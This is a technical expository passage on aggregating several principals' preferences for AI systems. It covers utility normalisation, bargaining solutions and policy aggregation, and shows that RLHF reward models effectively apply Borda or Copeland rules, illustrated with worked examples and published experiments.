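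Variance scaling also lets irrelevant information change the principals' weights. Suppose an assistant will face one of two situations, each with probability one-half, and must make a yes-or-no choice in either. One principal cares only about the first choice and another only about the second, so their utilities have equal variance across policies. Now suppose that in the second situation the assistant will also notice whether a distant star looks slightly red or slightly blue, with equal chances. Neither principal cares about the star, but the assistant's policies can now give different answers for the two colours. Many of them make the choice the second principal wants for only one colour, which halves the variance of that principal's utility and increases their weight by 41%. Range and mean-max scaling avoid this because the best, worst and average utilities across policies stay the same.

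Armstrong likes mean-max scaling best in spirit, since an agent's job is to improve on a random choice. He doubts that the worst possible outcome should matter and worries that counting it would invite extortion. Yet range scaling, which he calls the "dumbest" method, had the best formal properties. *Statistical normalization methods* favours variance scaling instead, because it most plausibly gives everyone an equal say. Armstrong also reports Cotton-Barratt's finding that variance scaling resists lying in some circumstances, provided that a principal doesn't know what the others want. In the example, the principals do know each other's preferences, and principal 1 can make A win under any of the three methods by scoring B at 0.

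Armstrong later proposed a different baseline in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019). This method divides each principal's utilities by how much they would lose if random dictatorship made the choice instead of them. Adding copies of an option, or options that nobody would choose, doesn't affect the scaling. In the example, random dictatorship picks A with a probability of two-thirds. Principals 1 and 2 would each lose 0.67 and principal 3 would lose 4, so after scaling A leads by 4.5 points, with or without C. Unlike random dictatorship, this method can also select an option that everybody ranks second.

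The drawback is that people who agree with each other count twice, once because there are more of them and again because random dictatorship already suits them. In a choice between two options, a majority of two to one has the influence of four to one. Armstrong saw this problem but found no fix that kept the method continuous. Removing somebody's favourite can still reverse the order of the remaining options when majorities form a cycle.

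One could instead use money as the unit, as economists do when they add up consumer surplus, but Peitler and Schlag show that the result depends on which good is used as the unit. Suppose one plan gives Ann a bag of coffee, which is worth three bags of tea to her. Another gives Bob two bags of tea, each worth two bags of coffee to him. Ann's plan is better by 3 to 2 when measured in tea, but Bob's is better by 4 to 1 when measured in coffee.

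### Relative utilitarianism and a fixed reference set

The ranking depends on the option set because the scale is recalculated whenever the options change. One could instead fix a large reference set of possible outcomes in advance, scale each principal's utilities from 0 to 1 on that set, and keep that scale whichever options are available. If the reference set is A, B and C, B beats A by 2.33 to 2 even when C is unavailable.

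Adding utilities on a 0-to-1 scale is called *relative utilitarianism*. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) showed that it is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's conditions for preferences over lotteries. They mainly weaken independence, so that the collective ranking can respond to strength of preference. They accept the weaker condition because the evidence that somebody strongly prefers A to B has to come from how that person compares A and B with other options.

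An example from David Pearce, retold by Peitler and Schlag, shows how the reference set can reverse the ranking. Four of five kindergarten children prefer plan X, which gives each of them 1,001 toys, to plan Y, which gives them 1,000. The fifth child has an illness that is fatal under X but cured under Y. If the reference set contains only X and Y, X wins by 4 to 1. If it also includes, for each of the other four children, an outcome in which that child dies, the extra toy adds almost nothing to their scaled utilities, and Y wins by nearly 5 to 4.

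Peitler and Schlag derive both ways of scaling from similar principles. They call an option comparable to a set if every principal is indifferent between it and some lottery over the set, so it falls within everyone's existing utility range. If removing comparable options must not change how the rule ranks the rest, and preferences about unavailable options don't count, then the rule has to scale utilities on the current option set. If the rule must instead give one ranking that holds for every option set, and only preferences about comparable options outside the set can be ignored, then the scale has to come from all possible options, as in Dhillon and Mertens' rule.

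Their argument also explains the equal weights. With three principals, we can add three outcomes, each best for one principal and worst for the other two. A rule that treats principals alike and ignores the names of outcomes must rank these outcomes equally. By Harsanyi's theorem the rule is a weighted sum, and on a 0-to-1 scale each added outcome's total is the weight of the principal who likes it, so the weights must be equal. Removing the added outcomes changes nobody's range. The full proof requires at least 2n + 4 possible options for n principals, or 14 for five.

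It is hard to decide which outcomes belong in the reference set. Suppose somebody adds an outcome D that principals 1 and 2 rate 2 and principal 3 rates −12. D widens principal 3's range, so the gap between A and B counts for less on that principal's scale, and A now beats B by 2.67 to 2.33. Peitler and Schlag object to an earlier theory by Yves Sprumont because a planner who could handpick the relevant set could justify nearly any decision. Using every possible outcome removes that discretion in principle, but a developer can hardly list every response a language model might give, let alone find each person's best and worst. Giving every principal the same range may also be unfair if one has much more at stake than another.

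### Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining

Bargaining theory avoids comparing utilities by starting from what each party gets if they fail to agree, the *disagreement point*. John Nash's solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over that point. Doubling one party's utilities doubles every product, so the choice stays the same. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed giving each party the same fraction of the most they could gain, and making that fraction as large as possible.

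Suppose an employer and a worker divide 100 euros, and both get nothing if they disagree. In an example from Peitler and Schlag, the worker gets a fraction w of the money, the employer's utility is 1 − w, and the worker's is w^0.4, so extra money matters less to the worker as the wage rises. The table shows the wage in euros that each method recommends, first when any division is possible and then when a law bans wages above 50.

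| Method | Any wage | No wage above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of utilities scaled from 0 to 1 | 22 | 34 |
| Nash | 29 | 29 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 35 | 25 |

None of the methods recommended a wage above 50 before the cap. Nash's solution therefore does not change, since it satisfies option-set consistency. The cap lowers the most the worker could get, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky wage falls. It also shrinks the worker's range, and scaling that smaller range up to 1 gives each euro of the worker's wage more weight in the sum, so the wage that maximizes the sum rises.

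Kalai and Smorodinsky wanted a party never to end up with less when its possibilities improve. When the law is repealed, their own solution passes this test, since the wage rises from 25 to 35, but the scaled sum fails it, since the wage falls from 34 to 22. Peitler and Schlag accept both this failure and the violation of Nash's consistency condition because they think fairness can depend on which options are available.

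They themselves object that neither bargaining solution reflects a rational group preference. If both parties care only about expected money, either solution treats a coin toss for the whole 100 euros as equal to an even split and better than giving all the money to one of them. A group with von Neumann-Morgenstern preferences can't prefer a lottery to every one of its possible results. But people who toss a coin to decide who gets something often think the toss is fairer than simply handing it to one of them, and anyone who agrees has to give up one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

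Bargaining solutions also favor parties who can make credible threats. If both parties value money equally, a credible threat to cost the worker 20 euros if talks fail raises the employer's share under Nash's solution from 50 to 60 euros. For a shared assistant, it may be unclear what would happen if the principals disagreed. If the three principals got C whenever they failed to agree, principal 3 would veto A, and B would be the only action everyone preferred to C.

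### Combining policies

An assistant often takes many actions in a row, so its options are *policies*, which state what to do in every situation. A principal's utility for a policy is the average or discounted reward that the policy earns over time. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, note that watching a person act optimally cannot reveal the zero or unit of their reward function, so it gives no basis for adding different people's rewards. They propose voting on policies instead.

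Listing and ranking the policies would be hopeless, because their number grows exponentially with the number of situations. Alamdari and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible combinations of frequencies form a solid shape with flat sides, and a principal's average reward is a linear function on it. The method then scores a policy π for principal i by the share of the shape's volume that the principal likes no better:

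$$F_i(\pi) = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\{\pi' : J_i(\pi') \le J_i(\pi)\}}{\mathrm{vol}\{\text{all } \pi'\}}$$

Here J_i is the principal's average reward. A score of 0.8 means the policy is at least as good for that principal as 80% of all policies. Maximising the sum of these scores gives a version of the Borda rule, and maximising the lowest score gives what the researchers call the max-quantile rule.

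They prove that some policy always gives every principal a score of at least 1/e, or about 37%, and that no higher guarantee holds in general. Suppose one situation offers three actions, and each of three principals objects to a different one. The fairest policy takes each action a third of the time, and each principal likes it at least as much as four-ninths of all policies. With more actions and principals, this share falls towards 1/e. The max-quantile policy is also relatively easy to compute if one can estimate volumes. Finding the plurality winner is NP-hard, even approximately, and how hard it is to find the exact Borda winner is an open question.

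Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, five principals each cared about a different warehouse, and the researchers drew the scale of each principal's rewards at random. Maximising the raw sum almost ignored one principal. The Gini index, which is 0 when all principals do equally well, was 0.44 for the raw sum, 0.29 for a rule that favours the worst-off, and about 0.02 for both the Borda and max-quantile rules.

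The experiment shows how badly raw sums work when the scales are arbitrary. It doesn't show that volumes work better than adding rewards scaled from 0 to 1, because the researchers didn't test scaled rewards. If the scales had reflected real differences in what was at stake, favouring the principals with larger rewards might even have been right.

Measuring volume also makes the result depend on how the developer describes the actions. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and two principals who want opposite ones. The max-quantile policy takes each action half the time. If the developer lists A twice under different names, most of the volume consists of policies that choose A more often than B. A policy that rarely chooses B then ranks fairly high for B's supporter, so the max-quantile policy chooses A about 71% of the time.

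### Principals who discount the future differently

Pitis shows that Harsanyi's weighted sum runs into a different problem over time. His example is a person who values both work and play. Play is worth 0.5 on the day, and each day of delay halves its value. Work is worth 0.3, and each day of delay reduces its value by only a tenth. The two could equally be a household robot's principals, one of them more impatient than the other. Adding both values gives:

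| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. The next day, the same calculation again favours playing for one day, so the agent plays every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that the conflict is general. He assumes that the individual and collective preferences all satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, and that today's preferences about tomorrow's choices match the preferences held tomorrow. He also requires the rule for combining preferences to accept any individual preferences and to respond to each of them. No rule meets all these conditions if the collective preferences depend only on the current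 situation and not on its history.

Let γ_i be principal i's discount factor, the value today of one unit of reward tomorrow, and let γ be the group's. Harsanyi's theorem gives principal i the same weight w_i today and tomorrow. In the group's utility today, principal i's future utility therefore has weight w_iγ_i. But if the group is consistent over time, it discounts its own future utility by γ, which gives principal i's future utility a weight of w_iγ. The two weights are equal for every principal only if every γ_i equals γ, so all principals must be equally patient.

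He solves this by multiplying each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor after every step, so the weights depend on the past. After one day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Playing again before starting work is then worth 2.68, while working straight away is worth 2.70, so the agent keeps to the plan. It has to remember only one extra number for each principal.

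This keeps the plan consistent by giving the first day's preferences control over all later ones. After ten days, the weight on play is 0.3% of the weight on work, however much anyone then wants to play. Pitis doesn't think people should have to carry out their ancestors' preferences for ever, so he proposes *historical discounting*, which gradually moves the weights back towards what the principals currently want. He tried it on a version of the example in which the person comes to value an occasional day of play. With a strong but fading memory of the first plan, the agent plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. That plan is worth 3.105 by the first day's standards, compared with 3.200 for following the original plan for ever and 2.635 for an agent that gives past preferences no weight.

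## How a learned reward model aggregates its raters

Developers who train language models on human feedback rarely have the utilities the previous methods require, so they fit a single set of scores to pairwise comparisons instead. Under idealised conditions, these scores rank responses by the Borda rule, so the ranking depends on which responses the developer showed the raters.

### Why the fit follows the Borda rule

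Fix a prompt, and let D(y) be the probability that the developer's sampling method produces the response y. For each comparison, the developer draws two responses independently from D and asks a random rater which is better. Write P(y ≻ z) for the share of raters who prefer y to z, and count a comparison of a response with itself as half a win. With unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry loss is

$$L(r) = -\sum_{y,z} D(y)\,D(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

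where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^{−t}) is the logistic function. The *Borda score* of y is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn response:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \sum_z D(z)\,P(y \succ z)$$

Now consider what happens to the loss when r(y) rises slightly. Each pair of y with another response z contributes two terms, one for the raters who prefer y and one for those who prefer z. The derivative of −log σ(t) is σ(t) − 1, so the first term changes in proportion to P(y ≻ z)(σ − 1) and the second in proportion to (1 − P(y ≻ z))σ, where σ is evaluated at r(y) − r(z). Together they come to σ − P(y ≻ z). Adding up over all z gives

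$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = D(y) \sum_z D(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big]$$

At the best fit this is zero for every response, and therefore

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted scores predict for y. So the fit reproduces every response's average win rate, although it may get individual pairs wrong.

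To finish the proof, let f(t) be the sum of D(z)σ(t − r(z)) over all z. The logistic function σ is increasing, so f is too. By the equation above, Borda(y) = f(r(y)) for every response y, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The win-rate equation is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Ernst Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) brought the Borda result into RLHF.

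The proof assumes that each response's score can be set independently. A neural network computes all the scores from shared parameters, and a model restricted in this way can rank a response above one that every rater prefers to it. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward function linear in fixed features cannot implement the Borda rule.

Every response must also face the same mix of rivals. A chess player who beats only beginners has an excellent win rate but doesn't get the top rating, because the Bradley-Terry model allows for the strength of the opposition. Similarly, if the developer compares some pairs unusually often, the fitted scores can rank responses differently from the raw win rates.

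Finally, the loss must have a minimum. If all raters prefer one response to every other, raising its reward always improves the fit, so the reward grows without limit. Developers usually add a penalty on large rewards, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show that with this penalty the ranking still follows the Borda scores if the comparisons are spread evenly. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show that a response's actual win rate equals its predicted win rate plus its reward multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

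### The five-principal profile

Three of the five principals rank the actions A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. If they compare only A and B, the best fit puts A 0.41 above B. Suppose the developer adds C, has all five compare each of the three pairs equally often, and uses no penalty. The win-rate equations then become

$$\sigma(r_A - r_B) + \sigma(r_A - r_C) = 0.6 + 0.6$$
$$\sigma(r_B - r_A) + \sigma(r_B - r_C) = 0.4 + 1$$

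The equation for C follows from these two. With B's score set to 0, A scores −0.31 and C scores −1.55. A has gone from 0.41 above B to 0.31 below it, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

| Pair | Principals who prefer the first | Probability under the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 42% |
| A and C | 60% | 78% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |

The fit gets all three pairs wrong, but in both columns A's two percentages add up to 120, B's to 140 and C's to 40.

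A single scale can't represent these preferences. Since everyone prefers B to C, B has to be well above C. If A were above B, it would be even further above C, yet two of the five principals prefer C to A. The logistic loss is high for confident mistakes, so those two principals' choices would add a lot to it. Holding A 0.41 above B and choosing the best place for C gives a total loss of 1.76 for the three pairs, compared with 1.68 for the best fit, which puts A below B and so mispredicts the majority's choice between them.

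*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same profile, with colours in place of actions, to show that RLHF violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The paper defines the condition much as Arrow did, but its example adds an option.

C doesn't have to appear as often as the others to change the result. Under independent sampling, the Borda scores of A and B are

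$$\text{Borda}(A) = 0.5\,D(A) + 0.6\,D(B) + 0.6\,D(C)$$
$$\text{Borda}(B) = 0.4\,D(A) + 0.5\,D(B) + D(C)$$

B's score is higher exactly when D(C) is more than one-fifth. So with the same raters, the reward model ranks A first if C makes up 15% of the sampled responses and B first if C makes up 25%. The sampled responses usually come from the model that the developer wants to improve, so that model's existing habits affect how the reward model resolves the raters' disagreement. Adding near-copies of a response has a similar effect, because raters then see that kind of answer in a larger share of comparisons.

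After training, the reward model's ranking is fixed, so removing C would not return A to first place. The inconsistency appears only when the developer trains a new reward model on a different sample, which makes it hard to notice in a finished system.

### From rewards to the model's answers

In the ideal case, tuning multiplies each response's original probability by e^{βr(y)}, where a larger β lets the model move further from its starting point. If A, B and C were equally likely at first, a model tuned with a β of 1 produces B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. With a β of 10, it produces B about 95% of the time and almost never produces C. If the raters had compared only A and B, and the model had been equally likely to produce either, a β of 10 would have given A about 98%. Including C in the comparisons therefore changes the model's usual response from A to B, even though the tuned model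 almost never produces C.

The Borda ranking determines how much tuning multiplies each response's probability, but not which response is most likely afterwards. If A was originally 30 times as likely as B, A remains more likely even with β at 10, because tuning favours B by a factor of only 21. Maura-Rivero and colleagues warn that a developer who relies on a strong penalty for drifting from the original model gets a compromise between the Borda winner and that model's behaviour, which is not guaranteed to be aligned with anybody.

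When three raters' rankings of three responses form a Condorcet cycle, all three responses have the same Borda score and should receive the same reward. Maura-Rivero and colleagues expect randomness in training to push one reward slightly above the others, and tuning then exaggerates the difference. A lead of 0.1 makes a response 2.7 times as likely when β is 10, and about 150 times as likely when β is 50.

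### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Some developers ask several raters about each pair and keep only the majority's answer, which Halpern and colleagues describe as common in practice. Every P(y ≻ z) then becomes 1 or 0, so a response's average win rate depends only on how many majority contests it wins. The proof above still applies, but the fitted scores now follow the Copeland rule.

In the five-principal profile, A is labelled as beating B and C, and B as beating C. A therefore gets the highest score, whether or not C is included. Because A wins every comparison, its score would grow without limit if there were no penalty. With a penalty, B's score is exactly halfway between A's and C's. The 3 to 2 majority for A over B affects the scores as much as the unanimous preference for B over C. If the developer then tunes the language model on these scores, the gap between A and B won't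 reflect how closely the principals were divided.

Majority labels work as intended only if the panel's majority matches the population's. Suppose the five principals represent a large population with the same proportions, and the developer draws a new panel for each comparison. A panel of three has a 65% chance of favouring A over B, and a panel of five has a 68% chance. The chances are the same for A over C, while every panel prefers B to C. With panels of three, A's two average win rates add up to 1.30 and B's to 1.35, so B still comes first. With panels of five, the totals are 1.37 and 1.32, so A comes first. Undoing the reversal here takes five raters per comparison, so the data costs five times as much as it would with one.

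Siththaranjan and colleagues ask which other rules a developer could apply to pairwise data. Suppose that in one case two raters rank three responses B, A, C and C, A, B, and in another case two raters rank them A, B, C and C, B, A. The raters split evenly over every pair in both cases, but the responses ranked first are B and C in the first case and A and C in the second. Plurality, which counts first places, therefore can't be computed from pairwise shares. Among rules that award points by position, only Borda can be computed from them, but so can rules based on majority contests, such as Copeland. A developer could train a model to predict how raters would split over any pair and choose the aggregation rule afterwards.

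### Hidden context

Disagreement between raters is one case of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is hidden context if the developer pools everybody's answers. The instruction the rater was following is another example, as is the day of the week if it affects what people prefer. Random errors also fit the definition. The utility of a response y with hidden context z is u(y, z), but the reward model must give y the same score for every z.

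Their main example is a chatbot that advises high school students about college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose information about the grant is worth 10 to the 20% of users who need it and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is 1.2 per user, but 80% of the feedback is against it, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that leave it out.

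Comparisons record only the order of a rater's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda score replaces each person's utility for a response with the response's percentile in that person's ranking of the sampled responses, and averages the percentiles. *Policy Aggregation* scored policies in much the same way. A response can't get above the 100th percentile, however much it matters to the person. This limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, which helps when those preferences are dangerous but does harm when somebody has a real need.

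Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility when raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, under a mild condition on that distribution. Careless mistakes fit this assumption reasonably well, but a rater who dislikes long answers fits it poorly, because that person deviates in the same direction on every long answer.

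One might expect the method to be safe whenever the majority agrees with average utility, but a counterexample from the same paper rules this out. Its numbers are close to those of the five-principal profile:

| Response | Utility | Average | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of raters, 0 for the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 for 90% of raters, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

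A majority prefers A to B, and A's average utility is more than twice B's, yet the fitted reward ranks B first. The 30% of raters who rank C between B and A gain only 3 in utility from getting B instead of A, while A's supporters gain 7 from getting A instead of B. Defenders of the Borda rule argue that the options a person ranks between two others show how strongly they prefer one to the other, but here C's position makes the 30%'s weaker preference for B look strong.

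### An experiment with two labelling instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had judged some pairs of responses by which was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. A reward model trained on both sets gets no information about which instruction applied to each pair. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on each set separately and on both together. They then used jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

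| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the accuracy but still preferred the harmful answer a quarter of the time. The researchers argue that this happens because jailbroken answers are often very helpful in the narrow sense, and the reward model adds that helpfulness to the harmlessness judgements, as a Borda count would.

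The researchers had to make the conflict sharper to get this result. In the original data, most prompts in the harmlessness set were attempts to elicit harm, so the model could guess the instruction from the prompt. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time when it used the original instruction. The experiment shows that mixed instructions can produce such errors, but not how often they do in ordinary training data. It also measures the reward model's scores, not the behaviour of a chatbot tuned on them.

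Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, predicts a range of utilities for each response instead of a single number. If raters disagree about a response for reasons the model can't see, its range should be wide. On the combined data, one version of the method attributed 53% of the variation in utility to the responses themselves, compared with 89% on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data. A developer can then score each response cautiously, near the bottom of its range. In the best case, this reduced the preference for harmful answers to 13.4%, with an accuracy of 66.2%. Cautious scoring in effect lets whichever group dislikes a response most veto it, which is sensible for harmful content but would also lower the score of the Pell Grant information.

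### What comparisons cannot reveal

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no algorithm can, in general, recover average utility from the same data. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. In both populations, half the raters prefer A and half prefer B, so any algorithm must treat the two alike and will be wrong about which option has the higher average in at least one of them.

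This example uses raters who always choose the response they prefer. Partly random choices carry some information about the strength of a preference, because people make fewer mistakes when they care more. With one rater, or several with the same rewards, enough comparisons recover those rewards up to a constant. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this fails with just two raters and two responses, even when both raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the data are unlimited.

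Their proof also compares two populations. In the first, both raters value B at log 2, or 0.69, more than A. Each therefore chooses A one time in three. In the second, one rater values B at log κ more than A, for some large number κ, and the other values it more by

$$\log\frac{\kappa + 4}{2\kappa - 1}$$

The first of these raters chooses A with probability 1/(1 + κ), and the second with probability (2κ − 1)/(3κ + 3). The average of the two probabilities is one-third for every κ, but B's lead over A, averaged across the two raters, is 3.1 when κ is 1,000 and 6.6 when κ is a million. An algorithm receives the same data in all these cases, so its estimate of B's lead must be far off in some of them, and the error can grow without limit as κ increases.

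The raters' average reward for each response can't be identified from the share of raters who choose it in each pair, because the logistic function flattens when preferences are strong. A rater who values B at 7 more than A chooses B 99.9% of the time. Doubling that difference hardly changes the choice data, although it greatly changes the average. Halpern and colleagues note that average rewards would be identifiable from these shares only if the probability of choosing a response rose linearly with its advantage in reward.

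With two such raters who contribute equally, the data still show which response has the higher average, because A wins more than half the comparisons exactly when its average is higher. With three raters, this no longer always holds. If two of them prefer B by 2 and the third prefers A by 10, they choose A 41% of the time, although A's average is 2 higher. Three raters who all prefer B by 0.35 would also choose A 41% of the time.

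These results assume that the developer sees only pooled answers to pairwise questions, so collecting different data can help. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that, under certain structural conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population, provided they are linked to the same person. This requires keeping records that standard training discards. Asking raters for the best of three responses can also be enough, and the time a rater takes to decide gives some information about how strong the preference is. Even with this data, the developer must still choose a scale for comparing the strength of one person's preferences with another's.

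### Whether ordinary training respects majorities

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF has worked so well if it follows the Borda rule and so can overrule majorities. They attribute its success to a special structure in real training data. Developers usually pay for only one judgment per comparison, because a second would double the cost. Xiao and colleagues therefore assume that exactly one rater judges each pair of responses, possibly a different rater for each pair. They prove that the fitted rewards then reproduce the majority ranking when one exists, and put a Condorcet winner first if there is one.

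The proof uses the Copeland argument again. With one judgement per pair, every P(y ≻ z) is 1 or 0, so a response's Borda score counts its wins. The theorem is correct, but the "majority" for each pair is one person, so it guarantees only that the reward model agrees with the recorded labels whenever they form a ranking. Those labels may still disagree with most raters.

The five-principal profile shows how much this matters. Suppose the developer picks one of the five at random for each pair:

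| Recorded labels | Probability | Top response |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, A beats C, B beats C | 36% | A |
| B beats A and C | 40% | B |
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 24% | Three-way tie |

A is the Condorcet winner among the five principals. The fit satisfies the theorem in every row, but it puts A alone at the top only 36% of the time. If one randomly chosen principal judged all three pairs, the procedure would be random dictatorship, and A would come first 60% of the time. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) restates the finding for RLHF with a single evaluator per comparison. Readers who miss that condition could easily take the result as a defence of how RLHF treats diverse raters.

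The assumption about labels is partly plausible. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of its procedure, in which a rater ranks between four and nine responses to a prompt, giving one label for each pair. But many public datasets contain only two responses per prompt. The theorem is then trivial for any one prompt, and the ranking depends on how the reward model combines different prompts. A network trained on thousands of similar questions treats similar responses alike. If 60% of raters prefer the cautious answer to the bold one, about 60% of the labels across those questions will favor caution, and the fitted model will again average win rates as the Borda rule does.

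The Borda result is an idealisation too. Procaccia and colleagues assume plenty of comparisons for every pair of responses, but acknowledge that a response generated by a language model may appear in only one comparison. Both theorems treat each response as a separate item with its own score, which real reward models don't do. The Borda account is still the better guide to what happens when people disagree, because it allows for more than one opinion about the same kind of response.

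A simpler explanation of RLHF's success is that raters often agree. Halpern and colleagues say RLHF methods have done well on tasks where evaluators largely agree, and the Borda and Copeland rules seldom conflict when most people want the same thing. Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a by-product of limited budgets. They warn that it could disappear if developers collect several opinions per comparison, and recommend using majority labels in that case.

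They also question whether a language model should always give the majority's answer. If three people prefer one response and two prefer another, they think it fairer to produce the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. For more complicated profiles, they propose dividing the raters into groups whose preferences a single set of rewards can represent, then averaging the groups' ideal distributions, weighted by group size. As an approximation, they suggest using each response's share of first-place rankings. In the five-principal profile, this gives A 60%, B 40% and C 0%, as random dictatorship does. Standard training with β at 1, starting from equal probabilities, gives 38%, 51% and 11%, so it doesn't match these proportions even when the developer has complete data from all five principals.

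## Duplicate responses and larger comparison sets

A language model can express one answer in many ways, so the responses a developer samples often include several versions of the same answer. Xu and colleagues show why this matters with the example of a chatbot that tries to guess people's favourite pet. Half the population prefers dogs and half prefers cats. When people choose between the words "dog" and "cat", they split evenly. If "feline" is also on the list, cat lovers pick at random between their two words, so "dog" keeps half the choices and "cat" and "feline" get a quarter each.

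A model that satisfies Luce's ratio condition gives a different prediction. It assigns equal weights to "dog" and "cat" because they are equally popular, and it assigns "feline" the same weight as "cat" because the two words mean the same thing. Each word then gets a third of the choices, so adding a synonym for "cat" reduces the share for "dog" from a half to a third. With nine words for cats, the predicted share for "dog" would be 10%. Such a model, called a *logit model*, extends the Bradley-Terry model to any number of options.

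Paraphrases are far more common than exact synonyms. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few kinds of answer. Responses within a cluster may differ only in wording, length or the order of the explanation. The number of versions of each answer depends as much on how the developer samples and filters responses as on what people like.

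### Choosing the best of several responses

Some systems learn from choices among more than two responses. Xu and colleagues mention software that suggests several replies to a customer service agent, who picks one. Under the logit model, each response's share of the choices is proportional to e^{r(y)}.

Suppose a share q of raters likes one kind of answer and the rest like another. Every set contains m responses of the first kind and n of the second, and raters choose at random among the responses of the kind they like. Each response of the first kind then gets q/m of the choices, and each response of the second kind gets (1 − q)/n. The best fit reproduces these shares, so the rewards for the two kinds differ by

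$$r_1 - r_2 = \log \frac{q/m}{(1-q)/n}$$

This is positive only when q is greater than m/(m + n). The first kind gets the higher reward only if the share of raters who like it exceeds its share of the responses in the set, which may require more than a simple majority.

In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, 60% of raters prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another. Each set contains two responses of the majority's preferred kind and one of the minority's. The majority splits evenly between its two responses, so each gets 30% of the choices, while the minority's response gets 40%. The fitted reward is therefore higher for the minority's response than for either of the others, by log(4/3), or 0.29. If one of the majority's responses is removed, the remaining one leads by log(3/2), or 0.41.

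When a language model generates the sets at random, their composition varies. A set with only one kind of answer gives no information about which kind people prefer, so only mixed sets matter. If the model produces the first kind with probability ζ and each set has k responses, the first kind's average share of the mixed sets is

$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^k}{1 - \zeta^k - (1-\zeta)^k}$$

Xu and colleagues prove that if q is below F, then with enough data the tuned model almost always produces the second kind. In their simulations, 60% of raters liked the first kind, and the starting model produced it 80% of the time. With four responses per set, F is 66%, so the tuned model favours the second kind. A starting model that usually produces what the majority prefers makes this failure more likely. *Direct preference optimisation*, which tunes the language model on the comparisons without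 fitting a separate reward model, fails in the same way.

With two responses per set, F is one-half for any starting model, because a mixed pair always contains one response of each kind. The majority's answer then gets the higher reward, so ordinary pairwise training avoids this problem when there are only two kinds of answer.

### The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 experiment

Xu and colleagues tested the prediction with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, language models that were current in 2023. They sampled 200 answers from each model to one question, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and used half for training and validation and half for testing. GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. GPT-4 also acted as the raters. It was told to pick the best concise answer 30% of the time and the best informative answer 70% of the time.

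The researchers built two training sets of 800 queries each and used them to train reward models based on the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2. They then tested these models on 1,000 new pairs, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4.

| | One answer from each model | One from GPT-3.5, three from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's share of the answers | 50% | 75% |
| How often raters chose a GPT-4 answer | About 70% | About 70% |
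| Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | About 70% | Below 50% |
| Answer with the higher reward | GPT-4's, almost always | GPT-3.5's, usually |

The formula predicts this reversal because 70% is less than 75%. It puts the GPT-3.5 answer ahead by log(9/7), or 0.25, which implies that 56% of raters would prefer it to GPT-4's in a pairwise comparison. If raters had chosen GPT-4's answers 80% of the time, the reward model should have ranked the two kinds of answer correctly even with four answers per query.

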